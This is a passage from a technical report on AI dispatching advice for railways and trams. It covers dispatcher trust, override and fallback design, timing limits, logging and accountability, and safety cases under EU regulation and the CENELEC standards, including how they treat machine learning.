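The dispatchers also said that good decisions require a gut feeling that nobody can measure or feed into a calculation, and they doubted that an AI could do well without it. Their doubt was reasonable, because part of this gut feeling may be information that the prototype lacked, such as how shaken a driver sounded on the radio. But dispatchers often disagree, so their intuition also needs checking. During training, an operator could ask them to write down their own choice before they see the tool's, and compare the two later.

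Explanations can also seem insulting. To the dispatchers, a list of factors implied that criteria and formulas could capture their experience. Better charts will not resolve the contradiction that Kopp and colleagues see in demanding that an AI explain itself when its users rely on an intuition they can't fully explain either.

A fear of replacement lies behind this. Kopp and colleagues raise the possibility that some dispatchers are reluctant to share what they know because it makes them indispensable, but add that even willing experts find such knowledge hard to put into words. The fear has a rational basis, because an operator that expects a wave of retirements has good reason to make its control centre less dependent on experienced people. A tool trained on their decisions is one way to do it. An operator can easily tell dispatchers that AI will only complement them, but that assurance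 is not binding.

Dispatchers could also lose their intuition if they rely on the tool too much. An operator would then have less of the expertise it needs to catch wrong advice, and might not notice the loss until the tool failed.

### Why advice still has to be understandable

If dispatchers can't tell what a recommendation is based on, they can only obey it or ignore it. In *How do principles for human-centred automation apply to Disruption Management Decision Support?*, Golightly and Dadashi draw this lesson from ARS. Signallers needed to understand what ARS was going to do and why, and to have enough time to step in. When they didn't, they were reluctant to work with it, and some switched it off.

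Golightly and Dadashi apply ten principles, which earlier research derived largely from ARS, to disruption tools. Automation should be reliable, competent and robust in varied conditions. It should make the relevant information visible, give feedback on its own state, and be easy to understand and direct. It should also help people look ahead, leave them responsible for the result, and protect their skills. The principles come from studies of users rather than tests of disruption tools, but some have practical consequences.

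In the 17:10 accident, for example, the dispatcher planned for a 45-minute blockage. If the police then promise to clear the track in ten minutes, the dispatcher must be able to change that one assumption and get a new plan. The tool should also show when a disruption is outside its scope. It should be useful on ordinary days too, because staff tend to ignore technology that they use only in emergencies.

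In *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, Mussi, Metelli and colleagues argue that simple explanations often fall short because users have to take them on trust, and that operators should be able to explore how the system behaves. The paper comes from the AI4REALNET project, and staff of the Swiss and German railways co-wrote it. A tool might let a dispatcher try out alternatives, ask questions that prompt a second look, or point out patterns in the dispatcher's own decisions. The last idea could help somebody who always rejects short turns on one line, but dispatchers who already fear replacement might see it as surveillance. The paper sets out a research agenda and reports no trial of these ideas with dispatchers.

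Its authors also warn that decision support often leaves people with more monotonous monitoring, which makes them less engaged. They want operators to keep tasks they find meaningful and to learn how their decisions turned out. Such tasks could let operators use the gut feeling that the Karlsruhe dispatchers considered essential.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because dispatchers can learn to understand a tool before a disruption starts. ARS doesn't display reasons for its next move, but many of the signallers who used it every day felt they understood it. During a disruption, the tool may only need to show one assumption that the dispatcher can challenge, such as "next tram has room for 30".

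### Display, training and staff involvement

The evidence supports a short display that shows the proposed measure, the best alternative, the difference between them, and the assumption most likely to change the result if it is wrong. The dispatcher should be able to correct that assumption directly. The display should also show how old the data are and distinguish between "no action needed" and "no result". Full explanations belong in training and in the review afterwards. Each feature addresses a documented problem, but an operator would still have to test the combination with its own dispatchers.

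Training should show dispatchers the tool's mistakes. In laboratory experiments, people who had seen an aid fail during training were less complacent afterwards. Training should also include correct advice that looks odd at first, or dispatchers will learn to reject whatever surprises them. *Interpersonal trust, institutional trust and trust in technology in Air Traffic Control* (2026) recommends training on the strengths and limitations of AI tools, along with protecting controllers' expertise. In a control centre, that would mean practising regularly without the tool and giving dispatchers time to tell one another where its advice has misled them.

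Dispatchers should help to design the tool from the start because they know which assumptions tend to fail on which lines. Mancuso and colleagues report that trust is stronger where users help to shape a system, but only three of the 25 studies they analysed involved users in both design and assessment. In a thesis on real-time rail planning tools, Charles (2014) argued that developers should consider the task and the organisation early, because both affect whether staff use and trust a tool.

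The operator should also state in writing how the tool will affect jobs and who may see the record of accepted and rejected advice. If managers use that record to rank dispatchers by acceptance rate, accepting wrong advice becomes the safer choice for the dispatcher. The record would then suggest high trust without showing which advice dispatchers had doubted.

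## Human override and fallback

A reject button gives dispatchers at most the authority to refuse a recommendation. To override the tool, they also need enough time to refuse, information that the tool does not have, another measure that would work, and an employer who does not hold refusals against them.

### Two ways to accept a recommendation

In the ADA-PMB pilot, as Zieger and Richta described it in 2025, a dispatcher can refuse a recommendation with no effort by ignoring the separate window. To accept one, the dispatcher has to find the trains in the main system and phone the signaller, which is why advice goes unused under stress.

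In the planned version, a warning symbol marks the conflict on the main screen. The dispatcher clicks the symbol, sees the proposed overtaking and accepts or rejects it. An accepted proposal goes to the screen of the signaller, who can also accept or reject it. The dispatcher and signaller speak only if they disagree.

This saves a lot of calls, but refusing now takes more effort than agreeing, because a signaller can agree with a few clicks but has to discuss a refusal. On a bad evening, that could be enough to make a signaller accept a doubtful case. If signallers could tap a reason, such as "track not available" or "train has a fault", refusing would be nearly as quick and the dispatcher would know what to change.

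The planned version depended on EDIS, a new dispatching system that replaced separate regional ones when DB InfraGO put it into service at the end of June 2025 (Sindl and Schnick, 2025, *Aus PRISMA wird EDIS*). In November 2025, the company aimed to have recommendations on dispatchers' screens by December 2026 and the full digital exchange with signallers by the end of 2027, according to Railway Gazette International.

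No dispatcher watches the traffic on parts of the line from Munich to Lindau. In a pilot that began there on 3 March 2025, signallers used ADA-PMB directly for the first time. The signaller receives the recommendation, decides whether to follow it, makes the safety check and authorises the movement. This workflow has one fewer reviewer than the two-person workflow, but the pilot did not remove anyone from the line, because signallers there were already doing the dispatching.

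The advice covers the whole line, but the signaller covers only a small part of it. ADA-PMB can now propose moving the place where two trains pass on a single track. A signaller can tell whether the local passing track is free, but can hardly judge whether the change helps trains 50 kilometres away. In Richta's diagram of the planned process, the signaller checks that the measure is safe and carries it out. A safe measure can still be a poor one, so where there is no dispatcher, the signaller needs to see the effect on other trains or be able to ask someone who can.

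Large measures, by contrast, have too many reviewers. *Requirements Specification for Automated Decisions and Decision Support for Traffic Management optimisation* (Tahamtan, 2023) sets out what European railways and suppliers want from such tools. In one of its examples, a conflict in region A requires a new route and a different platform in region B. The dispatcher for the wider network chooses the solution, then region B's dispatcher approves it, then region A's, and each of them needs time to read it.

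### Three minutes to decide

Suppose that a decision is due in three minutes, and that each step takes as long as assumed here.

| Step | Seconds | Time since the calculation began |
|---|---|---|
| Compute the recommendation | 60 | 1:00 |
| Transmit and display it | 20 | 1:20 |
| Understand it | 40 | 2:00 |
| Agree with the signaller and set the route | 60 | 3:00 |

The recommendation reaches the dispatcher with 100 seconds left, and the remaining steps take exactly 100 seconds. If it arrives a minute late, at 2:20, the route is ready at 4:00, a minute after the deadline. Even if the dispatcher accepts it without reading it, the other steps take 60 seconds, so the route is ready at 3:20, 20 seconds too late.

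The tool should not display this recommendation. Advice that arrives with 60 to 100 seconds left is more dangerous, because people can carry it out in time only if they skip part of the check. On these figures, the on-screen countdown should reach zero when 100 seconds remain.

ADA-PMB calculates once a minute, so even when nothing has broken down, a closure entered just after the snapshot waits almost a minute for the next run.

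Overriding also takes longer than accepting. If the dispatcher needs another 30 seconds to think of a different measure, the total is 40 + 30 + 60 = 130 seconds, and only 100 are available. The dispatcher can then only accept the advice or leave things as they are. Leaving things as they are added one minute to the total delay in the earlier example of the fast train behind the slow one, but a tram approaching the last points before a wreck would get stuck.

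Faster computing would leave more time for an override. Richta gives a target of under 30 seconds for S-Bahn traffic, and Tahamtan wants tools to stop calculating after 30 seconds and would prefer an answer in five. If the calculation took 30 seconds instead of 60, the advice would arrive with 130 seconds left, just enough for an override. Two further approvals at 40 seconds each would take 80 seconds, more than the 30 saved, so a measure that crosses regions has to start much earlier.

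### Something to check against

A dispatcher who checks an ADA-PMB proposal against the main control system sees mostly the same data the tool used, because the tool takes its main feed from there. This check can reveal a proposal that makes no sense, but not a closure that nobody entered, because it is missing from both screens.

Independent information mostly arrives by radio or telephone, which a tool like the Karlsruhe prototype cannot access. The calls that slow down ADA-PMB's present workflow therefore have some value, because a signaller discussing an overtaking may also mention that a set of points is faulty. An operator that removes most of these calls could still require one wherever staff have reported a fault in the last hour.

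The dispatcher also needs a way to modify a recommendation. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) applies its scheme for human oversight to air traffic control and lists three possible responses: accept, override or modify. Dispatchers often want to modify a recommendation, for example to turn back the next tram instead of this one. If the system only lets them accept or reject it, they have to reject it and start again.

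Prepared plans give the dispatcher an alternative that needs no calculation. The Taskforce Zuverlässige Bahn found that German railway staff usually improvise when a disruption occurs, and that agreeing on measures with everyone affected takes a lot of work and delays putting them in place. It recommends preparing standard plans in advance.

However, such plans go out of date. After a landslide in the Mangfall valley in Bavaria, DB InfraGO's *Temporäres Dispokonzept Hangrutsch Mangfalltal* (2026) suspended five agreed plans, including those for Munich–Rosenheim and Ingolstadt–Regensburg, while the restriction lasted. A control centre with an old copy could have relied on a line that trains could not use.

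Dispatchers must also be able to refuse a recommendation without penalty. Tahamtan suggests measuring the acceptance rate at each location and addressing it where it is particularly low, which could mean correcting a station's track data or telling its staff to accept more recommendations. ADA-PMB's pilot lets dispatchers rate each recommendation with an anonymous thumbs up or down. Because the ratings are anonymous, dispatchers can't be penalised for them, but nobody can ask them what was wrong either.

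Staff around Frankfurt followed ADA-PMB's advice on merging trains 7,183 times and did not follow it 3,048 times, according to Richta. They evidently reject some advice, but the 3,048 cases may also include advice that came too late or that nobody read. An operator would have to deal with each of these differently.

### If nobody answers

Tahamtan distinguishes three levels of automation. A semi-automatic tool waits for a person to approve a measure. An automatic tool carries out its highest-ranked measure after a delay unless someone vetoes it, and a fully automatic tool does so immediately. Unlike the semi-automatic tool, the automatic one therefore acts when a dispatcher doesn't respond, which is most likely when the dispatcher is busy with an emergency, such as a radio call with a driver who has just had an accident.

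The veto period can range from zero to a few minutes. If a proposal takes 40 seconds to understand and the veto period is 30 seconds, the measure takes effect before even an attentive dispatcher has understood it. An operator should call such a design automatic, even if it has a veto button.

A recommendation that would make passengers get off or give drivers new instructions should lapse if nobody answers it. Since doing nothing also has consequences, the tool should alert a colleague while there is still time to act and show what will happen otherwise, such as "tram passes last points at 17:16". Acceptances should lapse too. If the dispatcher accepts an overtaking and the signaller does not open it in time, the tool should remove it from the signaller's screen and notify the dispatcher that nobody carried it out. Otherwise, each may think the other has dealt with it.

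### Undoing a measure

In the Karlsruhe design, accepting a suggestion triggers the measure. Suppose that after the 17:10 accident, the dispatcher accepts a plan at 17:22 to turn five trams back, but the police unexpectedly clear the track at 17:24. One tram has already turned, one has just put its passengers off, and three are still on their way. The dispatcher can cancel the short turn for those three once each driver confirms. The other two trams, the replacement buses, the relief drivers and the passenger displays all need a new plan.

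The control system should show for each vehicle whether the instruction has been sent, confirmed, begun or finished, and offer to cancel only instructions that have not begun. An "undo" button would be misleading here, because nothing can restore the situation at 17:21. A ten-second pause before sending would catch an accidental click, but the three-minute example leaves no time for it, so the pause suits only less urgent measures.

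Reversing a decision takes even longer if drivers need formal orders. At the rates cited earlier from DB InfraGO's *Digitaler Befehl* (2026), a signaller correcting the orders for three trains one after another would need half an hour on paper, or six to nine minutes digitally. By April 2026 the digital procedure covered 80 per cent of the network and 83 per cent of signallers had completed the training, so some signallers would still have had to use paper.

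### Switching the tool off

In the air traffic example in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, controllers decide on individual recommendations and supervisors decide whether the system runs at all. A control centre could divide these decisions in a similar way. A dispatcher who gets nonsensical advice during a disruption should also be able to hide the advice for one area immediately, without finding a supervisor first.

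Designers need to decide beforehand how to handle the side effects of switching ADA-PMB off. Measures the dispatcher has accepted but nobody has carried out remain in force, so the dispatcher needs a list of them. If one copy of ADA-PMB stops, the copy for the next area should switch back to the ordinary forecast for incoming trains instead of using the last plan it received.

The tool can also fail on its own. Tahamtan wants it to keep detecting conflicts even if the part that calculates solutions fails, so that dispatchers can still see the problems and solve them by hand. The specification lists this mode and the backup architecture only as "nice to have", though with high priority. It requires a finished product to be available 99.9 per cent of the time, excluding planned maintenance. That still allows about 8.8 hours of unplanned downtime a year (8,760 × 0.001), all of which could occur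 on the day of a storm.

The control centre also needs enough staff to work without the tool. Golightly and Dadashi point out that switching off automatic route setting can make a service unworkable where planners have designed the timetable or the workstations around it. The same could happen with dispatching. Suppose a serious disruption requires 60 decisions an hour, each taking three minutes by hand and two with the tool. The work would need three dispatchers by hand but only two with the tool. If the operator cuts the shift to two and the tool then fails, those two dispatchers can make only 40 decisions an hour, and the backlog grows by 20 every hour.

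An operator that wants to be able to switch the tool off therefore has to pay for staff whom the tool seems to make unnecessary. This weakens the business case for the tool, at least where the savings come from smaller shifts. Keeping enough staff will be especially hard for operators that are already short of dispatchers. They could call in trained colleagues from other duties, or agree in advance to run a reduced timetable whenever the tool is down.

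### Keeping the skill

Richta uses the term "automation paradox" to describe how a railway that uses intelligent systems more widely also depends more on their being available and correct. She therefore recommends checking for each system whether the railway must keep a fallback that works without AI, and people qualified to use it. She considers this more urgent now because of the security situation and the railway's military importance.

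Most practice at handling serious disruptions without the tool has to take place in a simulator, where an instructor can block the same junction every week. Occasional shifts without the tool include too few serious disruptions. Suppose a dispatcher works 200 shifts a year, one in ten of them without recommendations, and a serious disruption occurs in one shift in 20. The dispatcher then works 20 shifts a year by hand and handles, on average, one serious disruption in them. At that rate, new staff would need years to see a handful.

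Dispatchers should practise the moment when the decision support fails as well as the work afterwards. Golightly and Dadashi describe how people who no longer take part in a process lose track of its state and of what the automation is doing. A dispatcher who has been accepting proposals for two hours may not know why six trains are standing where they are. In an exercise, trainers could switch off the advice halfway through a disruption and ask the dispatcher to explain the current plan to a colleague before continuing.

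When dispatchers practise without the tool in live service, passengers also lose time if the tool's advice is good. Practising on quiet days reduces this loss, but dispatchers learn less.

### What to record, and who answers for a mistake

Tahamtan lists what the system should store: each conflict, the settings at the time, the solutions and their ranking, which solution was selected and whether by a person or the system, and what the trains did afterwards. The records should be tamper-proof and kept for at least six months. A longer period seems wise, because a regulator looking for unequal treatment of train companies may want to compare records from a whole timetable year.

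The list leaves out much of what an override investigation would need. The log should also contain

- when the recommendation appeared, and whether anybody opened it
- whether it ended in acceptance, change, refusal, expiry or withdrawal
- the reason for a refusal, if the dispatcher gave one
- radio and telephone calls, with their times.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* notes that air traffic control already records voice calls and every action of the controllers. The Karlsruhe control centres, however, did not record their radio traffic. Without the calls, a controller who refuses a recommendation because of a driver's warning looks stubborn. The recordings are personal data about staff, so the transport operator has to limit who may listen to them and for what purpose.

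Golightly and Dadashi want the people who manage a disruption to remain accountable for the result, and Tahamtan likewise leaves acceptance or rejection to the dispatcher. Holding dispatchers accountable is fair only if they were able to refuse. If a short turn strands 30 people because the next tram is full, responsibility, leaving aside legal liability, could reasonably fall as follows.

| What happened | Who should answer for it |
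|---|---|
| The dispatcher had heard that the next tram was full, had time to refuse, and accepted anyway | The dispatcher |
| A colleague had taken the driver's call and had no quick way to pass it on | The operator, for how the room shares information |
| The advice appeared too late for anyone to check it | The operator and the supplier, for the time limits |
| The tool displayed "room for 30" although its passenger counter had failed | The supplier, or whoever maintains the counter |

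The log can also distort the review, because a dispatcher who rejects good advice leaves a record that the advice was right, while one who accepts bad advice can blame the tool. If managers review only refusals that went wrong, dispatchers will soon learn to accept the tool's recommendations. Reviewers should therefore also examine a sample of accepted recommendations, and ask in every case what the dispatcher could have known at the time.

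### When the check is only nominal

A control centre can have all of these arrangements and still check recommendations only nominally because there are too many. If a tool makes 60 recommendations an hour and each takes 40 seconds to understand, the dispatcher needs 40 minutes of every hour to review them. A dispatcher who also has to talk to drivers will start approving recommendations without understanding them. The dispatcher is then mainly there to take the blame, and everyone else may check less carefully because a human has approved the measure.

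This is a reason to automate some choices outright. If 40 of the 60 recommendations are trivial and the tool carries them out itself, the dispatcher has 20 left, which take about 13 minutes to read. Automatic route setting has already decided the order of trains in Britain for decades. Tahamtan also includes a design for decisions that come too quickly for people. The system could change the planned time for setting a signal, or how far a train has permission to run. Staff would be notified and could overrule it, but the specification describes a time window in which no manual intervention is possible. Without an added veto period, staff would often overrule the system too late to have any effect.

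A decision is suitable for automation if a mistake would do little harm, staff can easily reverse it, no passenger has to get off, and the right answer doesn't depend on information that staff get only from a call. Holding a bus for 30 seconds to even out the gaps would usually qualify, but short turns, cancellations and diversions would not. The operator would have to test automated decisions without relying on a dispatcher to catch errors. In the safety case, the operator has to decide how much a human check can be relied on to reduce risk, and the law may require a check anyway.

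The same choice can be trivial on one day and serious on another. At Lewisham, bringing the next train up close was a routine move, but it became a bad one once the driver ahead had reported trouble with the power supply. An operator could automate such moves if the system handed them back to a person as soon as a nearby driver reported a fault. That works only if somebody enters the driver's report into the system at once, which a signaller dealing with a disruption may not manage.

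## The safety case for an advisory tool

A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use under stated conditions. For a dispatching tool, an engineer first defines what the tool does and does not do, then lists the ways its advice could contribute to an injury. For each hazard, the engineer looks for a barrier that would still work if the tool were wrong, decides how reliable the tool and the barriers must be, and collects evidence that they are that reliable. Delay does not count as harm in this assessment, so a tool can pass it and still make thousands of people late.

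### Function and limits

Both tools in the table are invented. One advises the tram dispatcher after the 17:10 accident, and the other recommends diversions around a blocked main line.

| | Tram tool | Railway rerouting tool |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Recommends where trams turn back and where replacement buses run | Recommends a diversion and the order of trains on it |
| Advice takes effect when | The dispatcher accepts it and each driver confirms | The dispatcher accepts it and the signaller requests the route |
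| Must not | Move points, switch the power, or tell passengers to get off between stops | Set routes, let a train pass a red signal, or order an evacuation |
| Relies on | Tram positions, turning places, reports that staff enter | Train positions, closures, routes already set, each train's height, weight and power supply |
| Other parties | Drivers, wardens, police, bus company | Signallers, train companies, neighbouring control areas |

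If a tool can only display text, no fault inside it can move a set of points. The engineer has to confirm this by examining the data connection. A connection that carries accepted measures to the control system, as in the Karlsruhe design, could in principle also carry a measure that nobody accepted.

A safety case can easily leave out some of the other parties involved. Tahamtan notes that the effects of a dispatching decision are hard to predict, and that dispatchers consult the other parties so that solving one conflict does not create new ones. The safety case has to cover the same parties, because a diversion that is harmless in one area can send a train towards a tunnel in the next that is too low for it.

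### Hazards and barriers

| Wrong advice | Possible accident | Barrier | Could the tool's error disable the barrier too? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn a tram back where police and passengers are standing on the track | Tram hits a person | Driver running on sight | No |
| Send a double-decker replacement bus under a low bridge | Bus hits the bridge | Driver and route rules | Yes, if the driver's directions come from the tool |
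| Send all trams over a section with too little power | Trams stop and people climb out into traffic | Dispatcher | Yes, if the dispatcher sees only the tool's data |
| Give two trains conflicting routes | Collision | Interlocking | No |
| Divert a tall train through a low tunnel | Train hits the tunnel | Check by signaller or train company | Yes, if they use the same wrong train data |
| Move a train up behind one that has failed | Passengers climb down onto live track | Signaller, who can hold it at a platform | Yes, if nobody passes on the driver's report |

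The last column shows whether each barrier is independent. An interlocking detects trains with its own equipment, so a wrong position in the dispatching data does not affect it. A dispatcher who checks the advice against a screen fed by the same data is a much weaker barrier. The two rows involving stranded passengers have no technical barrier.

The list also needs to include hazards that arise when the advice is correct. A dispatcher may miss a radio call while reading the screen, or staff may mistake the interlocking's refusal of a recommended move for a fault. The signaller at Bad Aibling mistook a refusal for a fault with no advisory tool involved.

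### The European method for railway changes

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013) sets out how a railway in the European Union assesses the risk of a technical, operational or organisational change. An amendment in 2015 set the current numerical targets. The European Union Agency for Railways still presents the regulation as the method that applies on its web page *Common Safety Method for Risk Evaluation & Assessment*.

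The regulation does not bind the tram operator in the 17:10 case. It takes its exclusions from the railway safety directive, and the current version, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/798* (2016), excludes metros, trams, light rail and separate local networks. A tram operator can still use the method, which is sensible when the national rules contain little about software.

**Is the change significant?** A railway first decides whether the change affects safety at all. If it does, and no national rule settles the matter, the railway judges its significance by six criteria:

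- the credible worst case if the system fails, allowing for barriers outside it
- how new the change is, to the sector and to the company
- how complex it is
- whether the company can monitor it and step in
- whether the company can go back to the old system
- what it adds to earlier changes that the company did not consider significant.

The interlocking makes a collision on conflicting routes an unlikely worst case for the rerouting tool, but passengers could plausibly climb down onto live track. The tool is also new and complex. In its favour, staff can monitor the tool if it keeps a log, and the control centre can withdraw it if there are still enough staff to work without it.

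The last criterion matters for tools introduced in stages. Each of ADA-PMB's planned steps could pass as a small change, but together they remove most of the calls between dispatchers and signallers.

The railway weighs the criteria by expert judgement, with no set formula. If it finds the change insignificant, it only has to document why. The company that would have to pay for a full assessment therefore decides whether one is needed. The first use of a rerouting tool should probably count as significant, and a railway that disagrees ought to explain convincingly why the stranding hazard doesn't make it so.

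For a significant change, the railway keeps a record of every hazard and who controls it. It can use any of three methods to show that a risk is acceptable, and may choose a different one for each hazard.

A railway can address a hazard by applying a code of practice, meaning written rules that are widely recognised on railways and relevant to that hazard. If the rules cover the hazard, the railway need not analyse it further. Established signalling standards could cover conflicting routes in this way, but no comparable code exists for advice from a learned model.

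The railway can also compare the change with a reference system that has proved acceptably safe in similar use. Manual dispatching in the same room involves the same signallers and interlocking, but it is an imperfect reference. Dispatchers make different mistakes on different days, while a fault in the tool can recur at every desk until somebody corrects it. British automatic route setting has been used for decades, but a reference system must also still qualify for approval in the country that introduces the change. Automatic route setting would also be a poor match for a tool that works out diversions.

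The third way is to estimate the risk explicitly. The regulation sets targets for technical failures that could lead directly to an accident. If the accident would typically affect many people and kill several, the failure may occur at most once in a billion operating hours (10⁻⁹ per hour). If it would affect very few people and kill at least one, the limit is once in ten million hours (10⁻⁷ per hour). "Directly" means that nothing else has to fail. Wrong advice usually causes an accident only after a second failure, because somebody has to accept it, so the railway may use a less demanding target if it can show that barriers provide the same level of safety.

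An independent assessment body checks both the process and its results. It can be a department of the railway if it is independent and holds the necessary accreditation or recognition. It may not dictate which of the three ways the railway uses. The railway decides what to do with the assessor's report, but must justify any disagreement in writing. The railway then declares in writing that it has controlled all identified hazards to an acceptable level.

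### Three standards and four safety levels

CENELEC, the European standards body for electrical engineering, publishes the three standards that engineers use for most of this work. EN 50126 covers the whole process, from defining the system to taking it out of service. Its second part, *EN 50126-2:2017* (2017), contains the methods for deriving safety integrity levels (SILs). EN 50129 describes the safety case for electronic signalling systems. Its new edition, *Railway Application* (2026), came out in May 2026, and national standards that conflict with it may remain until 31 May 2029. EN 50716, *Railway Applications* (2023), covers software and replaces EN 50128. National standards that conflict with EN 50716 had to be withdrawn by 30 October 2026.

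EN 50129 deals mainly with signalling, and EN 50716 mainly with signalling and software on trains. A tool that only advises dispatchers may fall outside both standards, although an assessor would probably still judge it against them.

A SIL corresponds to a range of tolerable hazard rates for one function. The rates in the table come from *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, 2026), a paper by staff of the train and signalling manufacturer Alstom. The last column converts each range's upper limit into years of continuous operation.

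| SIL | Tolerable hazard rate per hour | Average time between dangerous failures |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ | More than 11,400 years |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ | More than 1,140 years |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ | More than 114 years |
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ | More than 11 years |

On the Copenhagen Metro, the interlocking has a safety integrity level (SIL) of 4 and the train door control has a SIL of 3. The dispatcher cannot have a SIL, because EN 50126 reserves the levels for electronic functions. A safety case can still count the dispatcher as a barrier, since the regulation allows operational as well as technical measures, but the safety case then needs separate evidence of how often dispatchers catch errors.

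For software, a SIL mainly prescribes how people develop and check it. Software does not wear out, so its faults come from mistakes in specification, design or programming. CENELEC acknowledges that nobody can yet prove that complex safety software is free of such mistakes. EN 50716 therefore requires an independent assessor from SIL 1 upwards. At SIL 3 and 4, the person who validates the software must not report to the project manager. A tool cannot earn a SIL solely by running for years without a dangerous error.

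### How strong the last barrier has to be

Suppose a tool makes 20 recommendations an hour, 1 per cent of them are wrong, one in 1,000 of the wrong ones would be dangerous if carried out, and the dispatcher misses 30 per cent of the errors.

20 × 0.01 = 0.2 wrong recommendations an hour

0.2 × 0.001 = 0.0002 dangerous recommendations an hour

0.0002 × 0.3 = 0.00006 dangerous instructions an hour

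That is one dangerous instruction every 16,700 hours, or about every two years if the tool runs around the clock. The rate is six times the upper limit for SIL 1. To bring it below 1 in 100 million an hour, the upper limit for SIL 4, a further barrier has to stop nearly all of these instructions:

0.00000001 / 0.00006 = 1 / 6,000

The barrier must fail no more than about once in 6,000 demands. An interlocking can meet this limit for conflicting routes. If it fails dangerously at a rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour and such a failure goes unnoticed for a year (8,760 hours), the chance that it is out of action when a dangerous request arrives is at most 8,760 × 10⁻⁸, or about 1 in 11,400.

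However, the interlocking only protects against the dangers it can detect. If 99 per cent of the dangerous instructions involve conflicting routes and the other 1 per cent involve low tunnels or stranded trains, that 1 per cent gets through at a rate of 0.00006 × 0.01 = 0.0000006 an hour. This is 60 times the target, even with a perfect interlocking. Finding a barrier for the remaining hazards would therefore reduce the risk more than improving the interlocking.

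The 30 per cent figure is also doubtful, because a dispatcher may not spot every kind of error equally well. If a closure is missing from both the tool and the dispatcher's main screen, the dispatcher may miss the error every time. In that case the rate rises to 0.0002 an hour, and the last barrier must fail no more than once in 20,000 demands.

The regulation requires an estimate to be robust, so that minor changes in the assumptions do not produce significantly different safety requirements. This estimate is fairly robust to the dispatcher's performance, because the result stays outside SIL 1 whether dispatchers miss 10 or 90 per cent of the errors. It is much less robust to the share of errors that are dangerous. If that share is one in 100,000 instead of one in 1,000, the rate falls to 0.0000006 an hour, within the range for SIL 2. Nobody has good data on this share for dispatching tools,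 so a safety case should not depend on it.

In the tram case, the driver is usually the last barrier. Wrong advice to turn back among people on the track would probably injure few of them, so the operator might use the regulation's target of 10⁻⁷ an hour. With the same assumed figures, the driver must then fail to stop in time no more than once in 600 such encounters. A driver might manage this at walking pace, but it would be hard to prove. The operator can instead make the encounters rarer by not letting any tram turn back near the accident until the warden confirms that the track is clear of people.

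### Accuracy per decision and failures per hour

Lefebvre Renard and colleagues write that AI models typically aim for an accuracy of 80 to 99 per cent, which falls short of the hazard rates required for a SIL. Their conclusion is reasonable, but accuracy is the share of decisions that are correct, whereas a hazard rate is measured over time. At 99 per cent accuracy, a tool that makes two recommendations an hour produces one error every 50 hours on average, while a tool that makes 60 an hour produces one every 100 minutes.

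Accuracy also gives every error the same weight. Holding a tram for a minute too long and sending a bus towards a low bridge each count as one mistake, whereas a hazard rate includes only dangerous failures. To convert accuracy into a hazard rate, an engineer needs to know the number of decisions an hour, the share of errors that are dangerous and how well each barrier works, as in the calculation above.

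The same calculation can be run backwards. With no barrier except the dispatcher, the share of wrong recommendations would have to be

0.00000001 / (20 × 0.001 × 0.3) = 0.0000017

which means an accuracy of about 99.9998 per cent. Testing could hardly confirm this. As a rule of thumb, a tester who sees no errors in *n* independent trials can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below 3/*n*. Here that takes 1.8 million correct recommendations in a row, or more than ten years at 20 an hour. A major update to the tool would put much of that evidence in doubt.

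### What the standards say about machine learning

EN 50716 lists artificial intelligence and machine learning as "not recommended" for software architecture at all four SILs. It gives four reasons. Training data may lack rare but important situations. In the Karlsruhe prototype's data, for example, short turns made up fewer than one in 1,000 rows. Testers cannot see the structure of a trained model, so they don't know how much of it their tests have covered. It is also hard to confirm that a model has learned the right function. The Karlsruhe model learned to predict dispatchers' decisions rather than to help passengers. The fourth reason is that a model learns correlations instead of causes, so a small change in the input can completely change the output.

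CENELEC's April 2026 draft amendment, *Railway Applications*, adds guidance on AI but no new technical requirements. It explains that the "not recommended" entry concerns functions that run in operation and does not directly apply to "support tools". In the standard, support tools are programs that help people develop software, such as compilers and test generators, but a supplier could easily misread the guidance as exempting decision support. The consultation closed on 26 June, and CENELEC has scheduled publication for April 2027.

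More specific guidance comes from outside the railways. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues describe ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI in safety-related systems, as an interim document until the more detailed ISO/IEC TS 22440 is ready. TR 5469 divides an AI system into three stages: acquiring data, deriving knowledge from them, and generating an output. For the rerouting tool, an engineer could check the age of each closure report at the first stage, the range of training cases at the second, and each proposed diversion against fixed rules at the third. TR 5469 warns that traditional measures such as code coverage, the share of a program's code that tests have run, do not work for AI. It recommends safeguards in the design around the model and monitoring during operation.

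The ISO/IEC 24029 standards deal with robustness, meaning that a system keeps up its performance when its inputs or surroundings vary. For a single input *x*, mathematicians can sometimes prove a limit *c* such that

f(x + δ) = f(x) for every disturbance δ smaller than c

where f is the model's output. In the earlier overtaking example, letting the fast train pass causes seven minutes of delay and keeping the order causes eight. The recommendation stays the same as long as the forecast for the slow train is less than one minute too low, so *c* is one minute for that kind of error.

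Robust advice can still be wrong, though. A tool that tells every train to wait is perfectly robust because its advice never changes. A closure missing from the tool's data is also more than a small disturbance, and the tool may keep recommending the closed track even when its other inputs change slightly.

Lefebvre Renard and colleagues are also cautious about explanations. SHAP can misrepresent a model's reasoning when the model's inputs are correlated. In Karlsruhe, the number of stops already served and the distance from the start of the line would rise together, so SHAP might divide the influence between them almost arbitrarily. For now, they think only a model that people can read directly, such as a small decision tree, is a safe basis for a trustworthy explanation. This supports using fixed rules for the final safety check even if a learned model finds the diversion.

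### A sample operational design domain

An operational design domain sets out the conditions under which a system is meant to work. DIN DKE SPEC 99004, a German specification from May 2025, applies the idea to AI on railways. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues illustrate it with a system that inspects photographs of welds. Its domain restricts the brightness of the image, and limits the image's rotation to 30 degrees either way and the part's displacement to five millimetres.

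Conditions in a control centre are harder to measure. The following domain for the rerouting tool is a sketch, and its limits are invented.

| Condition | Inside the domain | What the tool does outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Area | The main line and two mapped diversions | Makes no recommendation beyond the boundary |
| Disruption | One blockage, confirmed by someone at the scene | Shows "no result: second blockage" and the prepared plans |
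| Traffic | Up to 60 trains | Warns of conflicts but proposes no solutions |
| Train positions | No more than 30 seconds old | Withdraws advice that involves the affected trains |
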